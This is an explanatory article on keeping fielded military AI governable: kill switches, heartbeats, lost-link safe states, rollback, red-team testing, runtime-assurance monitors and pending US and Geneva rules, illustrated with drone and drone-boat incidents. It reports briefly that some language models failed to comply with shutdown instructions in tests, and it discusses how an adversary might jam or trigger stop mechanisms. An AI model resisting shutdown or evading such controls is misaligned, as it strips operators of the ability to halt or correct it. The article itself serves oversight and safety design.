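# Kill switches, model rollback and red-team and blue-team testing for military AI in service

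## What it means for fielded military AI to be governable

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in sensor data, steer vehicles, select targets or prepare information for commanders. Most newer systems learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They also change after they enter service, because developers retrain them, adjust their settings and send new versions to equipment in the field. Such a system is governable when the people responsible for it can watch, correct, disengage or deactivate it while it is in use. Armed forces have three ways of keeping that ability: they can stop a system that misbehaves, return it to an earlier version, and attack and defend it in repeated exercises.

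Testing before delivery settles far fewer questions about a learned model than about a shell or a gearbox. The US Defense Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, lists the reasons: outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can shift them, the models are opaque, and developers change the configuration so quickly that a test result may not carry over to the next version. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training) and a large language model billions, and testers generally can't tell what those numbers mean by reading them. The guidebook excludes "procedural AI", in which people wrote every rule, because ordinary software testing can handle it. A recogniser's good results on desert footage give little assurance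 about how it will perform in snow, or how its replacement will perform. Some of the work of assurance therefore falls to whoever controls the system in service.

### What "stop" means for different systems

A kill switch is any means of making a fielded system stop a function, or stop altogether, on command or automatically. Disengaging an AI removes its control over a function while the platform keeps running, whereas deactivating a system shuts it down completely. Designers usually also choose a safe state for the system to enter when it stops, such as idling for a ground vehicle, hovering for a quadcopter or flying home for an aeroplane.

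Recognition models on drones and vehicles are the easiest case. The worked example from here on is a hypothetical army fleet of 200 unarmed reconnaissance drones, each with a recogniser that marks possible targets for analysts on the ground. If a commander disengages the recognisers, the drones still fly and send pictures, but analysts have to find the targets by eye, which is slow.

Autonomous weapons are harder to govern. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which negotiates in Geneva, describes such a weapon in its *Rolling text* (2025) as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Not every military drone fits that description, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. But the person who activates any autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as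 Anews explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Nobody can therefore tell in advance exactly when it will be too late to stop one. An operator might be able to call off a loitering munition, a small explosive aircraft that circles until it finds something to hit, only until some moment in its final dive. A stopped weapon is also harder to make safe than a reconnaissance drone, which can land in a field, because a live warhead left there is a danger to whoever finds it.

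Decision-support tools do not move or fire anything themselves. In the conflict with Iran, General Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", while people remain responsible for decisions on the use of force, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Such a tool is easy to switch off, but by then its outputs may already be in target lists, briefings and other people's databases. Stopping it fully includes finding those outputs and marking them as suspect, which staff can do only if somebody recorded which entries came from the tool.

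A language-model service that drafts text or answers questions on request can be stopped by cutting off access to it. An agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by operating other software, may keep running after the chat window is closed. To stop it, someone has to end its process, revoke its passwords and keys, cancel its queued jobs, and work out which half-finished actions need undoing. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the armed force may not be able to shut it down directly.

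### The principle, the directive and the declaration

In February 2020 the US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI should be "governable". The department commits to building AI that fulfils its intended functions. The design must include ways to detect and prevent unintended effects, and to disengage a fielded system or shut it down if it starts behaving in ways nobody intended. The principle doesn't specify whether a person or an automatic device should do this. It lists detection first, which is sensible because a fault has to be detected before a person or device can respond to it.

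Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, is more detailed and narrower, covering autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon must finish its engagements within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions, or else break off or seek further input from the operator. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before formal development and again before fielding, senior officials must review weapons that select and engage targets on their own, except for some supervised defensive systems. The phrase about human judgment is the most important part of the directive, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that it has lacked a clear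 definition.

Rapid change is also straining the directive. At a hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems in large numbers, was to rise from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. She added that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, answered that it "absolutely needs updating". He cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from Iran, and he expected policy to change more often than before. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports the exchange, in which neither mentioned a finished revision.

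The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration repeats the governability principle in softer form, stating that states should have safeguards against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system.

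The declaration is not legally binding, so a state that ignores it breaks a political promise. The directive binds the department's own people, but the department's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress. Humanitarian law binds the parties to a conflict whatever technology they use, and it already contains a kind of duty to stop. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the parties to that treaty to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The article governs attacks and prescribes no equipment, so a force could comply by sending the order to stop by radio, cable or messenger. A recogniser or a language model that merely informs an attack falls under the article only indirectly.

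### What the Coons–Reed bill would add

On 8 June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), that would turn much of the American policy into law. Its stated policy is to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, under "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

The most important clause here would oblige the Secretary of Defense to deploy AI so that human operators keep "a means for human intervention to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended or illegal ways. This goes beyond the 2020 principle because a human must have the means, and because illegal behaviour counts even if the designers intended it. But the clause contains no time limit. Read strictly, it would forbid any weapon that flies beyond radio range, since its operators could not intervene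 while it was away, though a looser reading might allow one with a timer that somebody set before launch. The clause does not settle which reading is right, and engineers and lawyers will argue mostly about that.

The bill would also require the under secretary for research and engineering to verify each covered system before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. The check before fielding would include a monitoring regime that can detect changes in the environment, the data inputs and how people use the system. A verification would be valid for three years, after which the department would have to review a deployed system as though it had never been deployed.

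Three years is a long time for one verification of software to last, and the bill would also count a "substantially similar variant" of a verified system as verified. If the invented fleet moved from version 7 of its recogniser to version 8, and version 8 counted as substantially similar, it would inherit version 7's approval. A fleet that took a new version every month could go through 36 versions on one verification. The bill does require appropriate testing of later changes to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded, but a recogniser can keep every safety feature intact and still get worse at telling a lorry from an ambulance. Senator Adam Schiff's rival bill, which MeriTalk describes in the same article, ties new reviews to significant modifications of the AI. That seems the better trigger, although someone would still have to decide what is significant.

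The bill oddly defines its two "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the weapon's risk to life if it fails to act as designed. The risk is little or none at level 1 and moderate to high at level 2. An official can use these levels to see how dangerous a weapon is, but they don't specify what its operator should do.

Then there are the exceptions, most of which repeat carve-outs in Directive 3000.09. They cover, among others:

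- weapons under an operator's supervision that intercept time-critical or saturation attacks by engaging objects, not people
- non-lethal cyber capabilities
- mines
- unarmed platforms
- systems that are not weapons

The invented drones carry no weapons, so they would apparently be exempt from the duty to keep a means of disengagement, even though a strike may begin with a target nomination from one of them. A lawyer could argue that the recogniser is itself an "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill also regulates, and that the exceptions cover only "categories of autonomous weapon systems". Whether the duty applies is therefore open to argument, which is a flaw in a safety requirement.

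The most troubling exception would let the secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors from the duty to retain a human means of stopping it. A review would first have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The secretary would also have to notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption would stand only if none objected within 30 days. The reasoning has some merit, since a person who takes over late and badly can make things worse. But a weapon that performs better on average can still fail in a way that calls for a kill switch, so its average safety does not justify leaving the switch out.

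The bill would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for testing. Operational testing evaluates the whole system with real users in realistic conditions, whereas developmental testing happens during design and engineering. The director would have to confirm that systems work against adversaries who adapt, that trained operators can activate and deactivate the systems' functions, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms to correct unintended behaviour. The Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut this office by two thirds.

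The Senate Armed Services Committee included language largely similar to the bill's in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, systems would need methods for intervention or termination, fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the department would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The House draft is closer to a maintenance regime. According to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*, it contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying AI models faster.

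None of this was law in mid-November 2026. Congress still had to negotiate and pass a common text of the act, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the act's future uncertain and politically complicated. The elections of 3 November improved the provisions' chances because Democrats will take over the committees in January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

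### What the Geneva conference decided

International negotiators have worked on the same requirement, but only for weapons. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. The draft's wording on stopping weapons is weaker, saying that states "should" ensure that they can deactivate such weapons in a timely manner "and/or" build in mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" resolves the question of radio range, which the American bill leaves open, but it also lets a state use a weapon that no human can switch off after launch, so long as the weapon disables itself.

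Two other clauses apply to updates. States should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning as it operates, without human intervention. They should also review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Version 8 of a recogniser on an armed drone might well need such a review.

The experts reached consensus on a later text in September 2026. That text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 states had agreed to it, so the deactivation clause may have changed. In a statement transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye's delegation said that the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control.

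In November the text went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, which need not be that of a binding protocol. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, relying on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, and that any one country can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to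 negotiate a legally binding instrument. Until at least 2028, a state that fields an autonomous weapon with no off switch is therefore unlikely to break any treaty rule written specifically for such weapons, though it may well break the general law of war when it uses the weapon.

### One loop, five steps

None of these documents describes a working routine, and a kill switch alone does not provide one. The practices form a loop in which people detect a fault, stop the system, restore a version they trust, test it, and return it to service. The invented fleet shows how these steps depend on one another.

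Each of the fleet's 200 drones nominates two possible targets a minute, for a total of 24,000 an hour. At any moment, 50 of the drones are out of contact, behind a ridge or under jamming. If version 8 makes one more false nomination in every hundred than version 7 did, the fleet will produce 240 more false nominations an hour, and no single analyst will notice the increase. Someone will have to compare the two versions' error rates, which is possible only if the fleet logs which version produced each nomination.

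Suppose somebody does notice, and the commander disengages the recogniser, but the order reaches only 150 drones. The other 50 together go on making 100 nominations a minute. If they store what they cannot send, a drone that has been out of contact for half an hour will return with 60 nominations from the withdrawn version. For drones out of reach, designers can use a heartbeat, a regular signal to the drone, which enters its safe state if the signal stops for a set time. They can also use runtime assurance, in which an onboard monitor hands control to a simpler and better-verified fallback.

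A rollback replaces the release bundle in service with a known-good version, an earlier bundle that passed its tests and that engineers have kept ready. The bundle contains everything that fixes the model's behaviour in service: the weights (the parameters that training produced), code, settings, thresholds, prompts and data versions. If the engineers restore version 7's weights but keep the confidence thresholds they tuned for version 8, the fleet is flying with a recogniser that no one has tested. The 50 silent drones still carry version 8.

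Testing before the return to service is the step a commander under pressure will most want to skip, because people must search footage by eye until it is finished. This testing includes red-team and blue-team exercises. A red team plays the adversary against the system, and a blue team detects, contains and repairs the damage, whether a red team or a real enemy caused it. In a simulated campaign, the red team links a series of actions towards a military goal instead of trying a single attack. Against this fleet, a sensible red team might attack the kill switch rather than the recogniser, because an enemy who learns how to trigger it can blind the army by stopping 200 drones without shooting any down.

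## How a stop command works

The narrowest stop command aborts a single engagement. For example, an operator calls off a loitering munition during its dive, and the munition climbs away and may attack another target a minute later. The command must take effect before impact.

An operator can go further and disengage one function, as when the commander of the invented fleet switches off the recognisers. This is usually the least disruptive way to stop a faulty AI, provided the designers kept that function separate from everything else. If a drone also steers by what its recogniser detects, switching off the recogniser will affect the steering.

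An order to stop a platform halts the whole machine. A ground vehicle brakes, a boat cuts its engine, and a quadcopter lands. An aeroplane would fall if it stopped, so it flies somewhere safe instead. Destroying an aircraft in flight is the last resort, used when it no longer responds to its controllers and is heading towards people. Safety officers at missile ranges do this with a flight-termination system, which has its own receiver and cuts the engine or sets off a charge. Nobody can undo that order, and the wreckage lands on whatever is underneath.

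Recalling a fleet means giving one of these orders to every machine of a type. Unlike a worn gearbox, which affects one vehicle, a bad release bundle is in every drone that received it, so a fault in one drone is a reason to suspect all 200. A recall is also hard to carry out, because 200 drones that turn for home together will arrive at one airfield together, many with low batteries.

An even wider stop would pause military AI on both sides of a war. Kyle Brown, a US Army battalion commander, and two co-authors propose it in *Preventing a flash war*, published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. They borrow the idea from the "circuit breakers" that halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast. American markets adopted these after trading algorithms worsened the crash of May 2010. A treaty would require all military AI to have a breaker, which would trip when an "escalation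 metric", based on factors such as the number of combatants and the spread of the fighting, rose too quickly. Attacks would then pause or slow while surveillance continued.

Brown and his colleagues concede that a battlefield has no centre from which to halt fighting the way an exchange halts trading. An aggressor might also take ground while staying below the threshold. They answer that the metric could cover subtler aggression, that defenders could keep a right to respond in proportion, and that a local defeat is better than a general war. But neither side could easily tell whether the other's weapons had really paused, and both would have reasons to falsify the numbers behind the metric. It is more practical to build a way for a commander to stop his own machines, because that doesn't depend on an enemy's honesty.

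### From fault to safe state

A stop on command starts when somebody detects a fault. A person with authority decides to act, a radio or network carries the order, and equipment on the platform executes it, which engineers call actuation. The platform then settles into its safe state. The delay is the sum of the times:

total delay = detection + decision + transmission + actuation + settling

Suppose version 8 of the invented fleet's recogniser starts marking every parked lorry as a missile launcher. Analysts notice after 35 seconds, and the duty officer takes 15 to decide. The order takes 5 seconds to reach the drones and 5 more to take effect. The recogniser's safe state is "off", so settling adds no time, and the total is 60 seconds. The 150 connected drones each make two nominations a minute, so they make 300 more before they stop.

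The other 50 drones, a quarter of the fleet, lost contact just as the fault began, and the order cannot reach them while they are out of contact. Their heartbeat limit is five minutes, so each can make ten nominations before its recogniser switches off. In the worst case, they make 500 of the 800 suspect nominations. The number will be lower if some of them regain contact early and receive the order.

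A drone could also lose contact 59 seconds into the fault, just before the stop order arrives. Its five-minute count would start only then, so its recogniser would keep running until almost six minutes after the fault began. Fifty such drones would make nearly 600 nominations. To find the worst case, a designer has to add the heartbeat limit to the delay of the ordinary stop.

Faster radios would help very little here. Halving the ten seconds that transmission and actuation take would prevent 25 nominations. If the analysts needed an hour to notice the fault instead of 35 seconds, the connected drones alone would make more than 18,000 nominations. A subtler fault might go unnoticed for days.

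Each step can fail. Detection fails when a fault is too slight to see or when the operator's screen shows the wrong state. The decision can be delayed if the person watching has no authority to stop the system, and some operators see a fault and still do not intervene. Designers can assign both steps to an automatic monitor, but the monitor can have faults too. Terrain, jamming or a broken ground station can block the transmission. The command can also miss newly delivered drones if the address list is out of date.

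A drone can receive a stop command and still fail to carry it out, because its software has frozen or rejects a valid order. Confirming receipt is therefore not enough. Each drone should report that its recogniser is off, and the commander's screen should list the drones that have not reported. In the example, that list has 50 drones, and the staff can mark everything those drones send later as suspect.

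### When the order cannot get through

A heartbeat signal provides a way to stop drones that a stop command cannot reach. The ground station sends the signal about once a second, and each signal resets a timer on the drone. If the timer reaches its limit before another signal arrives, the drone stops without waiting for a command.

The limit is a compromise between stopping silent drones quickly and letting drones keep their recognisers through short gaps in contact. With a one-minute limit, the 50 silent drones would make at most 100 nominations instead of 500, but any drone that spent 90 seconds behind a ridge would lose its recogniser. With a 30-minute limit, drones would keep their recognisers behind almost every ridge, but the same 50 could make up to 3,000 nominations. The right limit depends on how long ordinary gaps in contact last, which the army can measure on exercises before choosing.

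A heartbeat sent automatically by a computer in the ground station shows that the radio link works, but it will continue even if the recogniser is marking lorries as missile launchers or the operator is asleep. If designers want it to show that a person is paying attention, they have to make the signal depend on something the person does, such as pressing a pedal, as a train driver does with a dead man's pedal.

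Once the timer runs out, the platform needs instructions for what to do next, known as its lost-link behaviour. A drone might climb to regain the signal, circle, fly home, land, or carry on with its mission and reconnect later. This behaviour also depends on software, which can fail.

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter that Northrop Grumman builds for the US Navy, flew off course during a test flight. According to FlightGlobal, operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. It then flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman, who explained that a program should have brought the helicopter straight back, but "that did not happen as planned".

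The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station. This took about 30 minutes according to a New York Times report cited by IEEE Spectrum, and about 20 according to the CNN report used in Defense Update's *Runaway FireScout Roams over Washington* (2010). The military nearly sent fighter jets. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, though The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's action contributed. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts until 20 September and moved the flights to Yuma, Arizona, according to Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010).

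Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned model was involved. An apparently simple instruction to fly home failed on a 3,150-pound aircraft in peacetime, with no enemy jamming the link. The second ground station resolved the problem, which is a good argument for having one. The incident is also an argument for testing lost-link behaviour by cutting the link in flight, over empty land, instead of trusting that the program will run when needed.

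Time and geographic limits work without any link. A crew sets them before launch, and the function switches off when the period ends or when the platform leaves a defined area. Such limits are one way for an autonomous weapon to meet the time-and-area rule in Directive 3000.09. A timer needs only a working clock, but it can leave the function running long after contact is lost. If the invented drones had a two-hour timer and no heartbeat, each silent drone could make 240 nominations instead of ten. A geographic limit needs a map and the drone's position, which usually comes from satellite signals that an enemy can jam or falsify. These limits work best as a backup to the heartbeat.

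### When the safe state is the dangerous one

Idling can be a hazard at sea, though it is usually harmless for a ground vehicle in an empty field. In May 2025 the US Navy was launching 30 drone boats that ran on Lattice, autonomy software made by the American company Anduril. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), as reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, reports that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. They soon became a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore through the night until nine the next morning. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration at once.

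The number of boats that idled is uncertain. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, drawing on the same newspaper report, gives "over a dozen". The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* summarises the company's reply, which mentions "several" vessels and a software fault that engineers fixed before testing resumed. Anduril argues that large integration events are the right place to find such faults and that the press picked a few bad days out of thousands of tests a year.

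Anduril has a point about testing, and most engineers would also want a boat to stop, not keep moving, when it can't interpret its orders. But the sailors' complaint is still valid, because a safe state for a fleet has to be safe when every boat is in it at once. The designers had apparently chosen a safe state for one boat, and many boats entered it together, at night, among other ships.

Two months later, in another Navy test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. David Jeans reported this for Reuters in August 2025, with videos of the collision. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, the rival companies that built the boats, declined to comment, as did the Navy. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive,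 2025) describes footage in which the struck boat is adrift and the other approaches from starboard at high speed. Stopping one machine is safe only if the machines around it can detect that it has stopped and steer clear.

Returning to base has different dangers. An enemy can find the base by following the drone. The drone may have to cross friendly air defences that aren't expecting it, and its battery may not last the trip. If the fault is in its navigation, as it seemed to be with the Fire Scout, an order to return sends it to the wrong place.

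Self-destruction keeps the machine out of enemy hands and leaves no live warhead for a child to find. The draft text from Geneva lists it among the acceptable mechanisms. But over a town, it may kill the people the stop was meant to protect. The self-destruct charge must also never go off in a storeroom or beside the launch crew.

The right choice changes during a single flight. A quadcopter over its own troops should probably land, but over enemy trenches it should perhaps erase its memory first. Designers can load several safe states and a rule for choosing among them by position, height and battery level. However, every extra rule needs testing, and a simple design that fails in known ways may be better than a clever one that nobody has fully tested. For the invented fleet, a sensible scheme would switch off the recogniser after five minutes of silence and leave the drone filming. After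 20 minutes of silence, the drone would fly to a meeting point well away from the airfield.

### Keeping the stop path away from the model

A stop order should not have to pass through the software it stops. If the recogniser has to process the order, a fault that corrupts its output may also prevent it from switching off. Engineers therefore put the switch downstream of the model. On the invented drones, a small program between the recogniser and the radio could discard every nomination once the stop order arrives. The recogniser might keep running and making errors, but none of its output would leave the drone. A stricter design gives the switch its own receiver, processor and power supply.

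The rule matters even more for language models, because a stop instruction typed into a conversation is more text for the model to process. In tests, some language models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions. An operator can stop an agent without its compliance by ending its process and canceling its access keys.

An accident on 23 June 2025 shows what can happen when the person in danger has no separate stop. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces an account of it from *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California, with the drones' engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock on one drone's autonomy mode. That mode ran on software from the defence contractor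 L3Harris and required the drone to stay 80 metres from every other object. The tow line kept the drone from getting that far from the towboat. The drone sped away, slowed, and swerved from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized.

The towboat's captain could not take control of the drone. He went into the water, and the drone turned and came back towards him at speed. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third crew pulled the man out. The episode lasted three minutes. A collision-prevention rule had caused the accident because nobody had designed it for a boat under tow.

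Official accounts are consistent with this story but less detailed. The Navy command responsible blamed an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on" and held a safety stand-down, a halt to review procedures, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. One of Jeans's sources blamed both this accident and the July collision on human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside autonomy software. Jeans also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. L3Harris told him it stood behind the safety and integrity of its product, and told Manson that the operator who made the mistake was not its employee.

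Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to the drone boats to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both are good repairs, because pressing the button doesn't depend on the autonomy software, and the display gives a captain towing a boat a few more seconds to cut the line if it enters autonomy mode. But a button on the hull is hard to reach once the boat is moving, so a towing crew would also need a stop that works from a distance.

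### Forged stops, false stops and missed stops

Enemies may try to forge a remote stop command, so a drone's software needs to authenticate each order, which means confirming that it came from the drone's own side. This is usually done with a digital signature. The command post holds a secret number, called a private key, and every drone carries a matching public key. The command post uses the private key to compute a signature for each order, and the drone uses the public key to check it. An enemy who captures a drone gets only the public key, which can't be used to sign new orders. The signed order must also contain a time or a counter, because otherwise the enemy could record a genuine stop order and broadcast it again later.

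Authentication can itself make a stop command fail. If a drone's clock has drifted, or if a technician loaded new keys onto only half the fleet, a drone may reject a genuine order as forged and leave the recogniser running. One remedy is to let any duty officer's key switch the recognisers off but require two officers to sign to switch them back on.

Signatures don't protect against jamming. An enemy who can't forge a stop order can still jam the heartbeat that protects the army from its own faulty recogniser. After five minutes of jamming, every drone within range of the jammer will enter its safe state, just as if its commander had ordered it.

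The choice between a stop that triggers too easily and one that fails when needed is a comparison of expected costs:

expected daily cost = (chance of a dangerous fault × chance that the stop fails × harm if it fails) + (chance of a false stop × loss from a false stop)

In an invented example, a dangerous fault begins on 2% of days, and failing to stop it does 1,000 units of harm. A sensitive stop, with a short heartbeat limit, fails 5% of the times the army needs it and triggers falsely on 10% of days. A less sensitive stop fails 30% of the times it is needed and triggers falsely on 1% of days. For the reconnaissance fleet, a false stop does 20 units of harm, because analysts go back to searching by eye. For a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship, a false stop might do 500 units of harm.

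| Expected daily cost | Sensitive stop | Reluctant stop |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance fleet | 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 + 0.2 = 6.2 |
| Missile defence | 1 + 50 = 51 | 6 + 5 = 11 |

The reconnaissance fleet should have the more sensitive stop and the ship the less sensitive one. With these figures, the choice changes when the loss from a false stop is about 56 units.

The weak part of this arithmetic is its use of an average loss for each false stop. That is fair for accidents, but an enemy would jam on the morning of his attack, when losing the recognisers might mean a loss of 200 units instead of 20. If every false stop were of that kind, the sensitive stop would lose 21 units a day and the reluctant one 8, making the reluctant stop the better choice for the reconnaissance fleet. Planners should therefore estimate the loss from a false stop at the worst moment an enemy could choose. They can also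 make both missed and false stops rarer by adding a second radio link on a different frequency, though this adds weight and expense.

### Zittrain's case and the objections to it

The best-known public argument for kill switches in weapons is about theft, not faulty AI. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain wrote *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* (2014) after the insurgent group ISIS had captured Mosul and three Iraqi divisions' worth of American-supplied equipment, including helicopters and Abrams tanks. The United States was then bombing equipment it had supplied. iPhone thefts had plummeted after Apple let owners disable their phones remotely, and Zittrain asked why a tank should not have the same feature.

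Zittrain's essay in Scientific American proposes an expiry date for weapons. A tank or missile would work after that date only if it received a coded "renew" signal from a satellite, which would be sent routinely unless the weapon had been stolen. This is a heartbeat with a very long limit. It suits theft, because thieves may keep a tank for years, but it would not stop a faulty recogniser before the expiry date. As evidence that such locks can work, Zittrain cites the permissive action links that prevent anyone from activating American nuclear weapons without the right codes, and the protected links that control military drones.

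Zittrain himself raises the main military objection, which is that a kill switch might fail when needed or, worse, that an enemy might hack it and trigger it. Tank crews start their vehicles with a switch because they might lose a key in battle, and they accept the risk that someone else could drive the tank away. Zittrain replies that ignition keys were the best technology of 1949 and that signatures are far better. His reply addresses forged orders but not blocked ones. Setting an expiry date months ahead helps against blocking, since an enemy would have to block every renewal for the whole period.

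Readers raised further objections in the comments on *Kill Switches for Weapons*, a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2014). One thought that giving hackers a new opening was a greater danger than captured equipment. This worry is fair for a rifle or a simple missile that has no radio. But a drone already takes orders by radio, so a stop order adds one message to a channel that the army has to defend anyway.

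Zittrain had mentioned a proposal to use satellite positioning to limit anti-aircraft missiles to one country. Another reader objected that jammers cost as little as a couple of hundred dollars. If the missile stops working when it can't determine its position, an enemy air force can disable it with a jammer. If it keeps working, a thief can use the same jammer to evade the limit. Inertial navigation, which estimates position from the missile's own movements, can bridge a short gap but is not reliable over months in a warehouse. The objection holds for geographic limits on stored weapons but is weaker for a drone that had a good position fix when it launched an hour ago.

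Several readers preferred that troops use explosives to destroy equipment they are about to lose. But troops may fail to do this, as at Mosul, where three divisions' worth of equipment fell into enemy hands. And when a drone comes down behind enemy lines, nobody is beside it to set the charge.

In Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, an interviewer objected that phone kill switches rely on towers and internet connections, which are rare on battlefields. Zittrain answered that some military hardware, such as remotely piloted drones, already depends on contact with a base thousands of miles away, and that the technology used to control drones securely might also work for kill switches. Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) argues that cost is a weaker objection for strategic drones than for shoulder-launched missiles. A secure receiver is a large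 share of the price of a cheap missile but a trivial share of the price of a large aircraft. The objection therefore still applies to the cheap drones that armies are buying by the thousand.

Zittrain considers whether the switch should be held by the army that bought the weapon, the government that supplied it or even the UN Security Council, and he admits that many buyers would go elsewhere if the supplier kept control. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers may already have that control. He also worries that governments would export more weapons because they trusted the switch, and that everyone would be worse off if thieves then learned to bypass it. He answers that governments already share such weapons without any restriction on their use. That is persuasive for exports, which were going ahead anyway, but less so for a commander who launches a doubtful recogniser he would otherwise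 have kept on the ground, because he believes he can always switch it off.

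## Automatic monitors that take over from the AI

A stop order works only if somebody has time to give it. In the worked example, the invented fleet's staff took 60 seconds, which is quick for a recogniser but far too slow for an aircraft in a dive. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times to tell him to recover, as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, software on the jet rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

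The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue because the software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), is a form of runtime assurance. At the average speed of that dive, the aircraft would have lost more than 13,000 feet in the 15 seconds that the fleet's duty officer took to decide. An onboard monitor needs no radio link or duty officer, and it works the same way whether it overrules an unconscious pilot or a neural network.

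### The parts of the design

The US Defense Department's guidebook describes a version in which a learned model that performs well on average but sometimes fails badly runs in parallel with a less capable but more dependable fallback. A monitor tracks the platform and the model, and a decision module uses the monitor's data to choose between the model's output and the fallback's in real time. The module also needs a rule for switching back to the model. On a drone, the learned model might fly fast between trees, while the fallback can only brake and hover.

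The design began as a way to change a control system's software safely while the system was running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described this use in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, which the guidebook cites for its decision module. Simplex, which came from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, lets an unproven controller run with a proven one ready to take over if the new one is about to cause a safety violation. The same researchers demonstrated it on a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing, in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998).

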